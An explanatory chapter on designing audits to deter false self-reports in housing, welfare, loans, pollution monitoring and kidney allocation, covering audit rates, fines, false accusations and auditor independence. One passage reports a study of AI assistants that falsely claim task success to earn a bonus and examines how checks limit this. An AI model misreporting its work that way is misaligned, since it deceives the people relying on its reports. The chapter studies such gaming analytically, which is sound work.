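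Changing the measure too often can discourage honest people more than cheats. If the course costs €500 and the priority is worth €200 a year, a tenant who expects the rule to change after two years would get back only €400, so they won't enrol unless the course is useful in itself. A forged certificate for €50 pays for itself within months. The office should therefore review the measure regularly but replace it only when it has evidence that the measure is failing.

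## Auditing reports, intermediaries and auditors

A housing office that suspects forged course certificates can keep counting the course and ask the college who attended. Each check takes staff time, so the office needs to know how few checks are enough to deter forgers.

Suppose a place is worth 1 to an applicant who can get it only by lying. The authority audits each recipient with probability *q*, and an audit always exposes a lie. The liar then loses the place and pays a fine *F*. On average, lying brings

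$$(1-q)-qF,$$

so it stops paying when

$$q\ge\frac{1}{1+F}.$$

If the only penalty is losing the place, the fine *F* is zero and the authority has to audit everybody, because a liar who is caught is no worse off than someone who never lied. If the fine is worth four times as much as the place, auditing one recipient in five is enough. Audits that miss some lies have to be more frequent to keep the same chance of catching a liar.

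| Fine, relative to the value of the place | Audit rate needed if audits catch every lie | Audit rate needed if audits catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | No rate is enough |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 40% |
| 9 | 10% | 20% |

The table assumes that the authority can take the place back. If it can't, the liar keeps the benefit and the fine is the only deterrent. The required rate is then 1/*F*, or one in four when *F* is 4, and a fine worth less than the place never deters anyone.

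Most liars also have some chance of a place without lying. The family in the earlier example valued a school place at €3,000 and could raise its chance from 20% to 90% with a false address, which cost it €200 in trouble. Suppose the city refuses a place to any family it catches lying and fines the family €1,000. Lying stops paying once the risk of getting caught reaches 51%. With a fine of €10,000, a risk of 15% would be enough to deter the family.

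### Whom to audit

*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) describes a social services agency that scores households partly on what they report about themselves and can audit only a limited number of them. If every household above a threshold gets help, the best policy is to apply the same audit rate to every household that cleared the threshold and might have lied to do so. All lies that clear the threshold bring the same benefit, so if the agency audited one kind less often, liars would choose that kind.

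The agency can skip households that its records prove eligible. Suppose 1,000 households clear the threshold, and government records prove 400 of them eligible. With a fine of 4, the agency needs 120 audits instead of 200. It should always audit a report that can't be true.

This policy minimises the maximum anyone can gain by lying, but it doesn't necessarily catch the most liars. An agency that knew which reports were most often false would catch more liars by focusing its audits on those, at least until liars noticed.

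A fixed number of audits can also fail when many people lie at once. Suppose 300 honest households clear the threshold with reports that might be false, and the agency has 60 audits. The audit rate is 20%, which is just enough to deter lying with a fine of 4. If another 300 households lie, the rate falls to 10% and each liar gains 0.5 on average. Estornell and colleagues consider one liar at a time, so their result doesn't rule this out. The agency could avoid the problem by committing to an audit rate and hiring more auditors when claims rise.

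False claims can't dilute the audits in this way when only the top *k* applicants get a place, because the number of recipients is fixed. With 100 places, 20 audits and a fine of 4, nobody gains by lying. With fewer audits, though, finding the best policy is NP-hard, even with only four applicants. Whether a lie succeeds now depends on who else applies, and some lies are so unlikely to reach the top *k* that auditing them wastes effort. Auditing all recipients at the same rate is a reasonable substitute. With *B* audits, it leaves a liar with at most

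$$1-\frac{(1+F)B}{k}$$

more than the best policy would. With 10 audits for the 100 places, that is half the value of a place, so the substitute can be poor when audits are scarce.

### When people can lie about several things

People deterred from lying about one thing may lie about another. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models an audit as an expected loss attached to each kind of false claim. In its example, a loan applicant can qualify by inflating her income, inflating her assets or earning a credential. If she is caught lying, she loses 2, half from losing the loan and half from a penalty. The table shows what each route costs her, including the expected loss from getting caught.

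| Route | No audits | Audits catch 5% of fakes | Audits catch 20% | Audits catch 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflate income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Inflate assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the lender checked only assets, the borrower would inflate her income instead. To make honesty at least as attractive as either lie, the lender has to catch 20% of false asset claims and 15% of false income claims. It can then keep using both figures, whereas a lender that couldn't audit might have to give them less weight or drop them.

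Planning these audits gets harder when different applicants can fake different combinations of claims. An applicant stops lying only when the lender has covered every combination she can fake. If the lender has a fixed total of audits, choosing which combinations to cover is NP-hard. If it can run as many audits as it likes, each audit costs the same, and it cares only about deterrence, it can find the best plan efficiently.

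People also differ in how much they lose when caught. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that, if the lender must audit everyone at the same rate, it may do best to let those with the least to lose keep lying, because deterring them would cost more than it is worth. Some fraud may therefore remain even when the audit rate is well chosen.

### Repeated allocation without fines

A food bank that hands out donated goods every week can't easily fine a member charity that exaggerates its need, and by the time it checks, people have eaten the food. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) studies this kind of problem. In each of *T* rounds, *K* participants report how much they value a single item, and the organiser gives it to one of them. The organiser can then pay for an audit that reveals what the item was really worth to the winner. The organiser doesn't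 know at the start what each participant usually needs, and can punish participants only by treating them worse in later rounds.

If the organiser audits every winner with the same fixed probability, fewer audits mean proportionally more misallocation. The adaptive rule avoids most of this trade-off. With *K* participants and *T* rounds, the total value lost compared with always choosing the right winner stays below a constant multiple of *K*², however long the system runs, and the expected number of audits grows no faster than *K*³ log *T*. Going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles the bound on audits, but doubling the number of participants multiplies it by eight. The bounds leave out constant factors, so a food bank couldn't use them to set its audit budget.

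The rule needs a good estimate of how often each participant would win if everyone were honest. Past reports are unreliable because participants may have distorted them to influence the estimate. The organiser therefore lets participants flag estimates they believe are biased, and Dai and colleagues prove that flagging these estimates is in participants' interest.

This works only if participants keep coming back. A family that applies for a school place once has no later rounds to lose. The model also assumes that each participant's needs follow the same pattern throughout, so it would not fit a charity whose need really rises in a recession.

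### How many innocent people an audit accuses

An audit can also accuse honest people. Suppose an authority audits 1,000 recipients, 50 of whom have falsified their reports. The audit flags 80% of false reports and 5% of honest ones, so it flags 40 guilty people and about 48 innocent ones. If the authority published the number of flags as its fraud count, it would overstate fraud by 75%. It can correct the total if it knows the error rates, since

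$$\frac{8.75\%-5\%}{80\%-5\%}=5\%,$$

but this doesn't tell it which of the accused are innocent.

As deterrence improves, a larger share of the people flagged are innocent. If only five people falsify their reports, the same audit flags four of them and about 50 innocent people.

The authority can run a second check on everyone it has flagged. If that check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, 32 guilty people and only two or three innocent ones remain flagged. But the two checks together catch only 64% of false reports, so with a fine of 4 the authority has to audit 31% of recipients instead of 25%. The extra auditing seems worthwhile because the second check spares about 45 innocent people in every 1,000 audits.

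The authority also has to choose between frequent audits and heavy fines. If an audit catches every lie, auditing 20% of recipients with a fine of 4 deters lying as well as auditing 5% with a fine of 19. Suppose that 5% of audits of honest recipients wrongly find a lie. Out of 1,000 honest recipients, an average of ten are wrongly punished under the smaller fine, and each loses 5 (the fine plus the place, worth 1). Under the larger fine, an average of 2.5 are wrongly punished, and each loses 20. The total loss is 50 either way, but the larger fine needs only a quarter as many audits.

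The argument against heavy fines is that one person who loses 20 may suffer more than four people who lose 5 each. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti build this into their model and find that a firm prefers the highest penalty the law allows and few audits, because it doesn't bear the harm to the wrongly accused. A public planner prefers lower penalties and more audits. For both, it is best to use only enough deterrence to stop the lying, because any further audits harm only honest people.

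Fines and false alarms can together be high enough that honest people stop applying. With a fine of 19 and an audit of every recipient, an honest recipient facing a 5% false-alarm rate loses 1 on average, which is the whole value of the place. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar limit on sanctions for organisations that train an AI model together without sharing their data. Sanctions must be strong enough to make harmful gaming unprofitable, but not so strong that they discourage useful cooperation. The evidence comes from simulations and a small machine-learning experiment, so it shows that such a limit can exist but not where it would lie in a working system.

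### Combining weak checks

Several weak checks can together make a strong one if their errors are independent. Three such checks that each detect 40% of false reports together detect about 78% (1 − 0.6³). If all three rely on the same population register, a false entry there causes them all to miss the same report, and together they still detect only 40%.

Checks that use different records can still miss the same false reports. Suppose half of all liars have forgeries good enough to pass every check, and each check catches 80% of the rest. Each check alone detects 40% of false reports, but three together detect only about 50%. An authority should therefore test all its checks on the same set of known false reports before multiplying their individual miss rates to estimate how many they would miss together.

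False alarms also add up. The next table uses the same 1,000 recipients, 50 of them guilty, and assumes that each check wrongly flags 5% of honest reports.

| When the authority flags a report | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A single check finds a problem | 20 | 48 |
| Any of three independent checks finds a problem | 39 | 135 |
| At least two of the three find a problem | 18 | 7 |

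One adverse result out of three is enough reason to ask somebody for more documents, but not to fine them.

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, uses the same multiplication to derive a limit on gaming by AI assistants that earn a bonus when they report success. If check *k* catches a false claim with probability *s*ₖ, the paper states that the share of claims that are false is at most

$$\prod_k(1-s_k),$$

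or 22% for three checks that each catch 40%. The proof assumes that the checks are independent, that a false claim brings no profit if a check detects it, and that the assistant can't influence how it is checked. Su acknowledges that independence fails if the assistant can affect which check it faces.

A more basic problem is that the product is the chance that a false claim gets through, not the share of claims that are false. The assumption about profit allows the penalty *F* to be zero, in which case an assistant gains by lying unless detection is certain. Suppose there is no penalty, and 100 assistants fail at their tasks and all report success. The checks catch 78 of them and 22 collect the bonus, but all 100 claims were false. With a penalty of 4, a 20% chance of detection would be enough to deter lying, so at 78% none of them could expect to gain by it. Designers who add checks therefore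 still need to work out the penalty.

The paper provides little evidence about the limit. In its simulation, basing the assistant's performance review on one measure instead of several raised the rate of false claims only from 11.5% to 11.7%. In 240 runs with two real language models, the rate did not exceed 1.7% under any set of conditions, so there was hardly any gaming for the checks to prevent.

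### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A good check can still fail if the person who carries it out has a reason to ignore violations. Many regulators let companies choose and pay their own auditors, who may lose a client if they report a violation. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of an alternative at 473 industrial plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, in the Indian state of Gujarat. According to 3ie, which supports evaluations of development programmes, 233 of the plants entered the new system, and the rest kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

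The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent agencies revisited a random sample of plants to repeat the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors also received a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were typically higher. Colombia's poverty scores showed the same kind of bunching. Duflo and colleagues found that under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully and gave far fewer plants a false report of compliance. The plants also cut their emissions.

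Plants were chosen for the new system at random, so this is strong evidence that the package worked. It doesn't show how much each part contributed, since the treated plants got random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat readings together. The deterrence condition suggests that the parts support one another. An auditor whom the plant can't hire or dismiss gains less from a false report, repeat readings make the false report more likely to be detected, and a bonus for accuracy gives the auditor more to lose. If a regulator only fixed the fee and let plants keep choosing their auditors, the auditors would still want to please the plants.

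Pollution is also fairly easy to audit because somebody else can measure it again. Emissions vary from day to day, so one conflicting reading doesn't prove that an auditor lied, but a pattern of readings just under the limit is hard to explain innocently.

### When the records hide the offence

Auditors who select cases by category will miss those recorded in the wrong one. US organ procurement organisations have special codes for passing over patients when they place a kidney out of sequence, the practice whose rapid growth weakened the kidney waiting list. They can also choose "other, specify" and type a note. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition* examined all US deceased-donor kidney transplants between 2021 and 2023, searching for notes under two of these "other" codes that clearly described an out-of-sequence placement.

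They found 122 such transplants in 2021 and 430 in 2023, when these made up 12% of all out-of-sequence transplants. Five organisations accounted for 66% of the 2023 cases. An audit that sampled only from the proper codes would have missed all 430, however large its budget. The true number may be higher, because the search could identify only cases with clear notes.

Some of this may be carelessness. Someone trying to conceal a placement would be unlikely to describe it in a note, and staff may have thought the note was enough. The concentration in five organisations could reflect local training as easily as a decision to avoid scrutiny. The miscoded kidneys were slightly better than the properly coded ones, with a median score of 51% against 55% on an index where lower is better, so difficult kidneys don't seem to explain the coding. Whatever the motive, these organisations' official rates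 were lower than their actual rates.

The federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) now produces a monthly report on each organisation for the national transplant network. HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* illustrates the format with an invented organisation and data up to November 2025. The count of out-of-sequence placements now includes code 799, one of the two "other" codes that the researchers searched. The other, 898, isn't on the report's list of codes. If the count leaves it out, an organisation could lower its reported rate by entering its notes under 898 instead of 799.

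The reports also cover how many hospitals had an offer before the organisation left the list, and which hospitals then received the organs. In the invented example, one hospital gets 6.4% of the organs placed out of sequence but only 2.7% of all organs. That is about ten out-of-sequence organs, when a proportional share would be four. An auditor could sensibly start with that hospital, but with numbers this small, a hospital may top such a table partly by chance.

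The format has other limits. It compares each organisation with the median, so if they all skip patients more often, each still looks normal. The data leave out organs that no hospital accepted, so the report can't show whether skipping patients saved kidneys. HRSA also has a good reason to keep the real reports private, since small counts could identify patients, but this prevents patients and outside researchers from using them to check an organisation or the regulator. Publishing several years of combined figures for each organisation might protect patients and still allow some scrutiny.

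### Where audits stop working

**Capped penalties.** Even auditing every recipient fails to deter lying if the fine is too small for the detection rate. When audits catch 40% of lies, the fine must be at least 1.5 times the value of the place. No realistic fine would outweigh a liver for a dying patient, and a poor family may be unable to pay even a modest one. The authority may then do better to penalise the doctor or organisation that made the false report, since they have a licence or contract to lose.

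Nobody can check an organisation's claim that following the list would have wasted a kidney, just as nobody can check that a family's ranking of schools reflects its real preferences. An auditor can check only that the file contains an acceptable reason. The paperwork then becomes another proxy, and people who are good at writing reasons do well.

**Captured auditors.** The agencies that repeated the readings in Gujarat could in principle have taken bribes too, and so could any inspectors added to check them. An authority can instead test the auditors by planting files it knows to be false among the real ones and counting how many they report. The count also gives an estimate of the detection rate, which the authority needs to set the fine. The test works only if the auditors can't recognise the planted files.

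**Audit measures can become targets.** Paying auditors for each fraud they find gives them a reason to flag doubtful cases. If this raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%, auditors checking the 1,000 recipients will accuse another 48 innocent people. The bonus in Gujarat avoided this because it rewarded auditors for accuracy rather than for finding violations. Audited organisations also adapt. HRSA now counts the hospitals that had received an offer before an organisation departed from the list, and an organisation could raise that count by sending its offers in large batches.
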